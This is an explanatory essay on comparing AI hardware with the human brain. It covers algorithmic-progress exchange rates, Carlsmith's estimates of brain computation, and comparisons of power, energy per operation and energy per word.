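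Kosoy asked what such a rate could mean. She doubted that old chess-style search could match AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, with any reasonable advantage in compute. She also doubted that chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3, however large they were made. If no realistic amount of 2020 computation can do what a later algorithm does, then there is no rate for converting later operations into 2020 operations.

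Xu answered that each algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, followed by steeply diminishing returns. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one may be only modestly better. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving after the old one stops. On this view, new algorithms let progress continue along a fairly smooth curve, and growing compute accounts for most of that progress. Kosoy found the smoothness suspicious because she saw no reason for the same relation to hold across very different algorithms.

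Xu conceded that the estimate of how many 2020 operations human-level AI needs might be wrong in the same way as a "1950-watt-equivalent". A forecaster in 1950 who measured computers by power could express every later machine as the number of watts a 1950 computer would need to do the same work, and the resulting curve might rise smoothly for decades. Even if those conversions were accurate, he would still have to know how many 1950 watts human-level AI required in order to predict it, and he would have no way to find out.

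Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this steady rate against history. He calculated that it implies the compute needed fell about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should then have been able to reproduce anything AI did in 2021, which he found absurd.

Cotra replied that she defines the requirement differently, by imagining a large team of good researchers in a given year, with as much money as they need and two to five years. The requirement is the compute they would buy under their best plan. The team could invent new methods, so it isn't limited to those of its starting year. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more compute, though she wasn't sure how much. Her definition gives the exchange rate a meaning, but nobody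 can measure the rate directly, because it depends on what an imaginary team would have discovered.

### What chess shows about the rate

Chess allows a direct measurement, because old and new programs can run on the same machines. In a comment that Alexander quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used data from a researcher named Hippke to compare Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. He avoided newer versions of Stockfish that use a neural network, because he wanted to compare only the computation used during play, and training the network takes a lot of computation beforehand.

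With the later software, a team could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. With the old software and later hardware, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing. Whether hardware or software contributed more depends on the level of play. Hardware contributed more at the 1995 standard, but software contributed more at the 2015 standard, because the old programs basically can't reach modern strength however much compute they have.

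Charlie Steiner, another commenter, suggested a simple formula for this pattern. He judged by eye that a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, plus a steady gain from software. Let compute grow exponentially with time t, and ignore all constants:

Elo = ln(ln(compute)) + t = ln(t) + t

The rating then rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The 1/t comes from hardware and shrinks over time, while the 1 comes from software and stays constant, so hardware contributes more at first and software more later. This is a rough description of one game, and Steiner warned that other problems may behave differently.

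He also mentioned that modern Stockfish beats older programs on equal hardware unless the hardware is so old that it lacks the memory to load Stockfish. The exchange rate between old and new operations can therefore depend on another resource, such as memory.

The estimated rate varies between kinds of AI. Alexander cites Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the lowest current estimate is a factor of about 3 per year. The table converts each rate into a yearly gain and extends it over ten years.

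| | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, at 1995 strength (50 times in 20 years) | 1.2 times | 7 times |
| Cotra's assumption (doubling every 2 to 3 years) | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 10 to 32 times |
| Image recognition (44 times in 7 years) | 1.7 times | about 220 times |
| Language models (low end of current estimates) | 3 times | about 59,000 times |

If the compute needed to reach a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, over ten years. A training run that needs 10^24 FLOP today would take a single H100 about 32 years at its full 16-bit speed. Ten years later, a run with the same result would need 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and the same chip could finish it in under five hours. If the yearly factor were 6, the ten-year factor would be 60 million.

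Nobody has shown that the rate for language models will hold for ten years, and it applies to the computation needed to reach abilities that models already have. Even so, these figures support the part of Yudkowsky's argument about growing knowledge. Over a decade, the brain's operations per second stay the same, while the computation engineers need for a given result can fall by a factor of thousands. A machine that matches the brain's operations per second this year may therefore have very different abilities from one that matches them in ten years.

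### Birds, butterflies and aircraft

Evolution and engineers have both solved flight, so it shows what a resource comparison looks like when the outcome is known. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (AI Impacts, 2020) compares two animals, the monarch butterfly and the wandering albatross, with nine machines, including the Wright Flyer and the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter plane.

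The best animal flyer was 3,000 to 20,000 times more efficient than the best machine when efficiency was measured as distance per unit of energy, but only 2 to 8 times more efficient when distance was multiplied by mass. Distance alone gives a machine no credit for its weight or for anything it carries, so a butterfly scores far higher than an airliner. Both results are correct, but they suit different purposes. A biologist who wants to know how far an animal can migrate on its fat needs the distance, while an airline that sells space for passengers and cargo needs the mass as well.

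Speed comparisons also depend on the unit. A Blackbird jet at nearly 2,000 miles an hour covers 32 of its body lengths each second, and a pigeon at 50 miles an hour covers 75, according to ScienceBlog's *Birds, bats and insects hold secrets for aerospace engineers*. The pigeon is more than twice as fast in body lengths per second, even though the jet is about 40 times faster in miles per hour.

Flying machines were less energy-efficient than animals on both measures, and aircraft still have not matched the albatross. Yet they fly and carry loads that no bird could lift, so engineers did not need to match animals' efficiency to build successful aircraft.

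An engine's power-to-weight ratio would have given a better forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that this ratio was the key variable for powered flight. The Wright Flyer's engine came close to bird muscle on this measure, so someone who tracked engines against birds could have predicted roughly when powered flight would arrive without understanding how birds fly. Kokotajlo thinks compute may be the key variable for AI, and that the brain's complexity is therefore a poor reason to expect a long wait.

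Alexander gives an example in which the same method fails. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that a ship will do so once it is as large as the Moon. The longest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ship lengths were doubling roughly every 18 years. Alexander deliberately sets the Moon's size at 350,000 metres, which is too small by a factor of ten. Reaching that length takes 10.8 doublings, which gives a date of 2052. The trend is real and the arithmetic is correct, but a ship's size has nothing to do with whether it can leave the Earth.

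Kokotajlo's case works because physics connects engine power to flight. An engine has to hold up its own weight, so power per unit of weight limits what can fly. No comparable theory connects operations to intelligence, but Alexander notes that computation can partly replace knowledge, since a programmer with unlimited computing power could play perfect Go by searching every possible game. Enough compute therefore always makes some solution possible in principle, although the crudest methods need more than anyone will ever have. The case for comparing operations is thus weaker than the case for comparing engine power but stronger than the case for comparing ship length.

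### What the argument rules out

Matching a brain's resource use doesn't by itself show matching ability. Even if an H100 performs as many operations per second as a brain, it doesn't follow that it can do one person's work, just as this doesn't follow for a laptop that uses 20 watts, as a brain does. That conclusion requires separate evidence of what a model running on the H100 can do.

It also rules out using the brain's figure as a neutral starting point. Humbali, a character in the dialogue, insists that people who are unsure should centre their forecast on a biological estimate and treat errors in either direction as equally likely. Yudkowsky answers that a base rate has to come from similar cases, and that engineers building AI are too unlike evolution producing a brain to provide one. The errors need not be balanced either. The estimate based on evolution was predictably too high,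 because it described a method that needs no understanding of minds, and researchers were bound to find one that needed less computation.

Yudkowsky objects to using the brain's resource consumption to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He accepts that the existence of brains shows such AI to be possible in principle. His objection also doesn't apply to comparisons that are about resource use itself. An H100 uses up to 35 times as much power as a brain, whatever either can do, and this matters to anyone who pays for electricity.

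Dividing a site's total speed by the speed one AI worker needs is still a sound way to estimate how many workers the site can support, but the argument removes the reason for using the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s as the speed per worker. An operator can replace that guess by measuring how many chips a working model needs for a given amount of useful work. The result would apply only to that model on those chips, so the operator would have to measure again for the next model.

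An upper bound also remains valid if independent evidence shows that some method works at that scale. Forecasts from training compute remain valid too if forecasters check the conversion rate against results as they appear. The brain can be a guide to how large a model to consider, but testing models is the only way to learn what that size achieves.

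## Count the operations

Any comparison by operations needs a figure for the brain, usually 10^15 FLOP/s. This is an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does. It can't be measured in a brain, because neurons don't add or multiply floating-point numbers.

Carlsmith examined this question for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a part that scientists understand fairly well, applying a physical limit on energy use, and working from the speed of signals in the brain. Cotra's forecast drew on his results.

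### What the figure means

Carlsmith explains his aim with an analogy. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge, and the only bridge across its river is steel. Engineers could work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. If they find that 100,000 would, the town knows that many are enough, though a better design might need fewer. Nobody can say how many bricks the steel bridge "equals" without first specifying what the bricks have to do.

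An estimate for the brain describes how much computation would be enough for a computer to match it, given the right software. It is not an estimate of the minimum needed or a count of anything the brain itself does. Matching the brain means turning the same inputs into equally good outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing working code within an hour. The computer can work in a completely different way and need not be conscious.

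Simulating a brain in detail is a different task and can take far more computation. The same is true of simulating a computer chip. The V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. A scientist who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10^19 a second. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Programmers have simulated the 6502, an early microprocessor, transistor by transistor. Their computer's clock was about a thousand times faster than the original chip's, but the simulated chip ran a thousand times slower than the original.

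A neuroscientist could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way by counting events at too low a level. They could also underestimate it if their model leaves out something the brain's performance depends on.

### Synapses times firing rate times operations

Carlsmith gives most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out everything else. In its simplest form, the estimate is a product of three numbers:

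operations per second = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

A computer can represent a spike's effect by adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. With 10^15 synapses and one spike per second at each, the total is 10^15 FLOP/s. With 10^14 synapses and one spike every ten seconds at each, the total is 10^13 FLOP/s. The table starts from 10^15 FLOP/s and changes one assumption at a time.

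| Assumption | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 10^15 synapses, 1 spike per second, 1 operation per spike | 10^15 |
| 10^14 synapses | 10^14 |
| 0.1 spikes per second | 10^14 |
| 10 spikes per second | 10^16 |
| 100 spikes per second | 10^17 |
| 100 operations per spike | 10^17 |
| One operation per synapse every millisecond, with or without a spike | 10^18 |

Several older estimates used a firing rate of about 100 Hz. Carlsmith rejects this rate because Lennie calculated that even an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith instead uses 0.1 to 1 Hz, although he accepts that 10 Hz is possible.

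Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 operations per spike covers details that a single addition misses. When a spike arrives, channels in the receiving cell open and then close over some milliseconds, so the spike's effect changes over time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise this change with few operations or leave it out.

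The largest jump in the table comes from whether the software updates synapses that are receiving no spikes. A synapse that receives one spike a second receives none in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. Carlsmith assumes that a computer can skip those milliseconds, but some brain simulations update every synapse at every step. He admits that his estimate depends heavily on this assumption.

**Learning** requires additional computation. Under a classic rule, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on when its two neurons fire, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which keeps it in the same range as signalling. This is one of his least certain steps because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Konrad Kording, one of his experts, suggested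 that learning might also adjust the channels in each neuron's membrane, which far outnumber synapses.

Brains also send signals by other routes, but Carlsmith doubts that these add much to the operation count. For example, neurons release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of neurons. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them, so a computer would have few such events to model.

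### How complicated is a single neuron?

A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires, which can take about as many operations as processing the spikes that arrive at synapses. A brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, but a typical model recalculates each neuron's state a thousand times a second or more, while an average synapse receives one spike a second or fewer.

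| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model, updated every millisecond | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network (Beniaguev and colleagues) | 20 billion | 2 × 10^21 |

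The artificial neuron outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates how ions flow through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than necessary and uses the computation it requires as his upper figure. Combined with the estimate for synapses, this gives an overall range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range that Alexander reported.

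The main reason to expect a higher figure is the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. A branch can do more than pass its inputs along. It can combine them so that their joint effect differs from their sum. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape limits the extra cost. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow one FLOP for each addition and ten for each non-additive step. Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,000 additions and one such step, or 1,010 FLOP. Now divide the inputs among ten branches, each with its own step:

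10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The last two terms cover adding up the ten branches and applying a final step at the cell body. They raise the total by only 11%. A tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so even in the extreme case the total grows by a factor of about 11. But if the computer skips silent synapses, it may still have to recalculate every branch each millisecond, and hundreds of branches per neuron could then multiply the total by a hundred or more.

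David Beniaguev and colleagues tested the complexity of a neuron more directly, in work that Carlsmith read as a 2020 preprint. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each did this accurately, explaining 94.6% of the variation in voltage. When the researchers removed the effect of NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from these receptors, which make the effect of an input depend on the voltage already present.

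For each millisecond, the first layer of the seven-layer network performs 5.7 million multiply-and-adds (1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels). The other six layers perform 3.4 million. Carlsmith rounds the total to 10 million per millisecond which, at two FLOPs each, is 20 billion FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the simple estimate of 10^15.

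This is evidence that neurons could be more complicated than simple models of them, but it doesn't show that matching a brain takes 10^21 FLOP/s. The network imitated another computer model, and nobody knows how closely that model follows a living neuron. The researchers called their network's size an upper bound because a smaller one might perform as well. The network also predicted the exact timing of spikes, but in many parts of the brain the firing rate may be all that matters.

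Predicting a system's behaviour can also take far more computation than the system performs. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed getting around this problem by training a living neuron on a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron succeeded, the case for a much higher figure would be strong. Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that it would.

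### Scaling up from the eye

Another method is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, count the operations the computer needs, and scale that number up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. Scientists know roughly what it does, and they can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out.

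About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the rest of the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on edges or motion in one patch of the image, ten times a second. In his experience with robots, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations:

1,000,000 fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec estimated that the brain is 75,000 times heavier than the retina, rounded this up to 100,000, and multiplied his estimate for the retina by that number to get 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

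Biologists have since found that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash doesn't come, and adjust to different levels of light. So Carlsmith also looked at two artificial networks that predict the retina's spikes, one trained on salamander cells and the other on primate cells. The resulting estimates for a human retina are 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

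These numbers depend heavily on how the computation is divided among cells. The salamander network uses about 20 billion FLOP/s to predict one cell, but only about 22 billion to predict 2,500, because nearly all the computation happens in layers that the cells share. The figure per cell can therefore be 20 billion or 9 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith used a figure near the lower number, and says he is unsure how many cells to assume.

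The multiplier for scaling from the retina to the whole brain is equally uncertain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Even the ratio of their weights is uncertain, since Moravec put the retina at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4. Across this range of multipliers, Moravec's method gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, and the networks give 10^16 to 10^20. A perfect model of the retina would remove only part of this uncertainty, because we still wouldn't know which multiplier to use or whether the rest of the brain works like the retina.

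Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network of the time, EfficientNet-B2, used about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace would take 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle guesses were that human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that it would occupy 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing the computation by that share of the brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the guesses "very made-up", and other choices gave answers from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

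### Limits from energy and communication

The two remaining methods depend less on knowing how neurons work. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer work, Carlsmith (2020) applies Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10^21 operations a second if each erased one bit, or about 10^21 if each erased eight.

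This limits what an ideal computer could do with ordinary operations on 20 watts. It limits the brain only if the brain erases at least one bit for every operation a computer would need to match it. That assumption is weak, because a system can in theory carry out complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Several experts were still confident that matching the brain takes far fewer operations than the limit. They argued that the brain's components are too wasteful to come close to it. Carlsmith found this persuasive, but the argument barely depends on Landauer's principle.

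The communication method starts from how much information the brain can move. AI Impacts estimated this in traversed edges per second (TEPS) and multiplied by the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS in supercomputers, which gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Christiano compared the brain's communication with that of a V100 GPU and found them similar, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The weak step in both is assuming that a brain balances communication and calculation as a computer does. Their results differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith hadn't checked either.

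### Carlsmith's judgement

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. "More likely than not" can leave almost a 50% chance that 10^15 is too low, so 10^15 is not an established upper bound.

He finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity. In one study he cites, the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions, so a computer might need to track about ten numbers instead of thousands. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow cells, using instructions in a small genome, and engineers don't face those constraints.

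Carlsmith's evidence may be biased in the same direction. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him were probably more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole. Even if his estimates are right, people may not know how to use the operations. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations, and computing power was not the main obstacle.

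### Why published figures differ so much

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015, last updated in 2019) collects estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. AI Impacts says some of them do not look credible, but most of the range comes from combining estimates that were made to answer different questions.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to emulate a whole human brain at several levels of detail. Participants in their workshop considered three of those levels the most plausible.

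| Level | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | The spikes that neurons exchange | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion flows within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals within cells | 10^25 |

The three figures differ by a factor of ten million, although they describe the same brain. They estimate the computation needed to simulate the brain, so they don't conflict with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, which estimates the computation needed to match its performance. Sandberg and Bostrom's most detailed level, which simulates individual molecules, would take 10^43 FLOP/s. A forecaster who quotes one of these simulation figures has to explain why a computer would need that much detail to do a person's work.

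Even the 10^18 figure is uncertain. Carlsmith points out that it doesn't seem to fit the method used for the other levels. That method would multiply 10^15 synapses by 10 operations and 1,000 time steps a second, giving 10^19.

Estimates of the same quantity can also differ because of their inputs. In 1998, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes a second and 5 bits per spike, and got about 10^17 operations a second. In 1996, Robert Freitas multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes a second, and got 10^14 bits a second. He then divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers handled 64-bit numbers, and reached roughly 10^12. Bostrom's result is about 10^5 times larger, although neither author had discovered anything about the brain that the other had missed. A factor of 50 comes from the total number of synapses, a factor of 10 from the firing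 rate, and a factor of 320 from the choice of unit.

Anyone who finds a figure for the brain should therefore check whether it refers to matching the brain or simulating it, which firing rate it is based on, and what counts as one operation.

### Why one operation cannot replace another

Even if the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain is right, a brain and a chip with the same figure on its datasheet may be poor substitutes for each other, because their operations differ in order, precision and kind.

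A computer can do many small jobs at the same time (in parallel) or one after another (in series). A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing the jobs one at a time, but a parallel machine can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

Two hypothetical machines each perform 10^15 operations a second. The fast machine has a million units that each complete a billion steps a second, and the wide machine has a trillion units that each complete a thousand. Both can finish a trillion separate jobs of 1,000 steps each in one second. But a chain of a billion steps, each depending on the one before, takes the fast machine one second and the wide machine a million seconds, or more than 11 days.

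A brain resembles the wide machine. Its spikes last about two milliseconds, so a chain in which each neuron triggers the next can complete only a few hundred steps a second. A GPU's clock is far faster, so the brain's operation count can be used to estimate how many operations a chip would need, provided the chip has enough memory for the intermediate results. A chip's count can't be applied to a brain in the same way, because no brain could carry out an arbitrary calculation of 10^15 operations in a second. For example, a computer multiplies two ten-digit numbers in a single operation, but doing it in one's head takes an enormous number of spikes.

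**Precision.** The simple estimate of one FLOP per spike doesn't require high-precision numbers. Studies that Carlsmith cites estimate that a synapse's strength holds between less than 1 bit and about 5 bits of information, and that a neuron's voltage is precise to 6 to 7 bits. He guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough. On that assumption, the comparison should use 8-bit speeds. A Rubin GPU would then equal 17.5 brains, which is between its 16-bit and 4-bit results, and an H100 without sparsity would equal two. If the model needed 64-bit numbers, as some simulations of chemical processes might, it would take about 30 H100s to equal one brain.

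**Peak and achieved speed.** An H100 serving a single user spends most of its time reading memory, so with a model of 10 billion parameters it achieves only about 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or a third of 1% of its 8-bit peak. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication never delay the arithmetic, so his estimates refer to operations a chip actually completes. He mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, when simulating a brain, didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapse strengths, so the program had to regenerate the brain's connections at every time step.

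Each connection in an artificial network takes two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. A synaptic operation needs no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. But an artificial neuron's output is more like a firing rate than a single spike, and a biological neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. By this reasoning, one multiply-and-add is equivalent to several synaptic operations.

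Other differences could instead raise the number of FLOP per synaptic operation. A real synapse sometimes fails to release its chemical when a spike arrives, and the chance of release varies from under 10% to over 90%. The chemical's effect spreads over time, and the synapse's strength changes with use. If these details matter to what the brain does, one synaptic operation could be equivalent to dozens of FLOP.

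A GPU also does work that a brain avoids. It usually multiplies every input by its parameter even when the input is zero, whereas a silent synapse performs no operation. In a white paper that Carlsmith cites, the chip maker Cerebras claims that 50 to 98% of the multiplications on ordinary hardware are wasted on zeros. Cerebras sells chips designed to skip these multiplications, so it benefits from a high estimate.

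### From a stock of chips to a number of minds

The calculation that gave 160,000 workers for a site of Rubin GPUs can also estimate how many human-equivalent minds a larger stock of chips could run. One million H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of about 10^21 FLOP/s:

10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 1,000,000 minds

The answer inherits all the uncertainty in the divisor. The table keeps the chips the same and changes only the estimate for the brain.

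| FLOP/s per mind | Basis | Minds on one million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's main range | 100 million |
| 10^15 | His figure that is more likely than not enough | 1 million |
| 10^17 | High end of his main range | 10,000 |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network | 1,000 |
| 2 × 10^21 | A seven-layer network for every neuron | none |

The properties of the chips matter less than the estimate for the brain, because the two ends of Carlsmith's range differ by a factor of 10,000. Using 8-bit speeds would double each number, and if the chips averaged a tenth of their peak speed, each number would be a tenth as large. Counting the chips more accurately would hardly help, because even a 20% error is tiny next to that range.

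The division also gives only the number of minds the chips could support if each mind needed the assumed budget, the software existed, and the owners used every chip for this purpose. Shiller makes the last condition explicit in his estimate of the number of digital minds, by which he means AI systems whose agency, personality, intelligence or similar traits make them candidates for moral consideration. They need not match a human. One of his two approaches projects the total capacity of AI chips and then assumes what share of it will run digital minds. The other estimates demand for each use separately, without considering chips.

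Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% range spanning several orders of magnitude. He also considers counting the computations performed by all digital minds instead of counting the minds. This would avoid deciding where one AI individual ends and another begins, but the total is hard to interpret unless we know how many operations a mind needs.

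He expects there to be enough computing power for most uses people want. If so, the number of digital minds will depend mainly on whether people want AI companions, assistants and workers that resemble persons, and we can't learn that by dividing the computing power of a stock of chips by 10^15.

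## Measure power and energy

Energy is easier to compare than operations because a joule is the same in a brain and in a chip, but it is hard to decide what to divide the energy by. An H100 draws 35 times as much power as a brain. The brain's advantage per operation depends on what counts as an operation, and the brain can use more energy than the chip per word of output.

### Power

The ratio of 700 watts to 20 is useful to an engineer sizing a battery or a cooling system, but it doesn't account for how much work the chip and the brain each do. Olin-Ammentorp makes this objection, since a chip can produce text for many people at once. If an H100 drawing 700 watts answers 100 people at once, it uses 7 watts per person, about a third of the brain's power. The chip's power draw also excludes the energy used to train the model.

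### Energy per operation

Dividing power by speed gives the energy per operation. For an H100 at its 16-bit peak, 700 watts divided by 989 teraFLOPS is 0.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. If a computer needs 10^15 FLOP/s to match the brain, the brain's 20 watts is equivalent to 0.02 pJ per FLOP. The H100's figure is again 35 times the brain's, because the two speeds are almost equal and cancel out. The calculation only adds the uncertainty in the brain's speed to the comparison of power. At the ends of Carlsmith's main range, 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain's figure would be 2 pJ and 0.0002 pJ.

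Olin-Ammentorp counts synaptic operations instead. A mean rate of 0.7 spikes a second across 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 operations a second, so each operation uses between 0.03 and 0.29 pJ. The H100 uses 0.7 pJ per operation, so the brain's efficiency advantage falls from 35 times to between 2.5 and 25 times.

That comparison still favours the chip, because a synaptic operation is usually matched to a multiply-and-add, which takes two FLOPs. But a chip uses less energy per operation when it works with numbers that have fewer bits. The table includes both adjustments. The Rubin rows use 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, which is each GPU's share of the whole site's power, including cooling.

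| | Energy per multiply-and-add, or per synaptic operation |
|---|---|
| H100, 16 bits | 1.4 pJ |
| H100, 8 bits | 0.7 pJ |
| Rubin GPU, 8 bits | 0.29 pJ |
| Rubin GPU, 4 bits | 0.14 pJ |
| Brain | 0.03 to 0.29 pJ |

Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey that Olin-Ammentorp used were less efficient than even the lower estimate for the brain. The review predicted that the gap would close in about ten years. By NVIDIA's stated figures, the Rubin GPU is already within the range estimated for the brain.

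But those are peak speeds, and the brain's figure is an average. An H100 serving one user reaches only a third of 1% of its 8-bit peak. If it still drew 700 watts, each FLOP would use about 100 pJ. The brain's figure is no more certain. Lennie estimated the firing rate in the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second. If the whole brain fired at that rate through 10^14 synapses, each synaptic operation would use 1.25 pJ, about the same as a multiply-and-add on an H100 at peak speed.

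Energy per operation is also an odd measure of efficiency. The brain's power is known but its firing rate is uncertain, so lowering the estimated firing rate raises the estimated energy per operation and makes the brain look less efficient. Yet a brain that does the same thinking with fewer spikes is surely better designed.

### Energy per word

Measuring output avoids this problem. People speak a median of about 200 words a minute, and the brain uses 1,200 joules in that time, so Olin-Ammentorp estimates 6 joules per spoken word. The review took the measured energy per token of 12 language models on recent NVIDIA GPUs and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than human brains did.

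This is a real result about well-run data centres. How far it extends depends on four assumptions, and the most important is batching, the practice of processing many users' requests together. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E(b) = (mb + k)/b = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy used to read the model's parameters from memory, and m is the energy that each extra request adds. Everyone in the batch shares k, and nobody shares m.

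By its specifications, an H100 running at 700 watts takes about 3 milliseconds and 2.1 joules to read a model's 10 billion 8-bit parameters. The arithmetic takes about 0.01 milliseconds and 0.007 joules. A model ten times as large needs ten times as much energy for both reading and arithmetic, and it has to be split across two chips because it doesn't fit on one.

| Requests in the batch | 10 billion parameters, joules per word | 100 billion parameters, joules per word |
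|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 42 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.18 |

For a single user, the larger model needs seven times as much energy per word as a person. With about seven users it needs the same amount as a person, and with 100 it needs a tenth as much. These numbers are idealised. Real chips run below their peak and also have to read each user's stored conversation, so m is larger in practice.

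The saving runs out when b reaches k/m, here 300 requests, where the shared work and the individual work take equal time. Beyond that, a larger batch mainly makes each user wait longer. With the smaller model, the time between tokens rises from 3 milliseconds for one user to 13 for a thousand. The low figures therefore apply to services with many customers waiting. A brain serves one user with little delay at 20 watts, and a household robot running its own model would also have a batch of one.

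The assumption of two tokens per word makes less difference, and it probably favours the human. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. That gives about 1.3 tokens per word, which would cut the models' figures by a third. Other languages often need more tokens per word.

Hidden tokens can reverse the result of this comparison. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and the user may never see it. If a 100-word answer takes 200 visible tokens and 4,000 hidden ones, the model produces 21 times as many tokens as the answer contains. The larger model's energy use in a batch of 100 then rises from 0.56 joules per word to about 12, twice the figure for speech.

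People also prepare, and the rate of speech leaves out that time. A writer who produces 300 words an hour spends 12 seconds on each, during which the brain uses 240 joules. A written word therefore takes 40 times as much energy as a spoken one, although the brain draws the same power in both cases.

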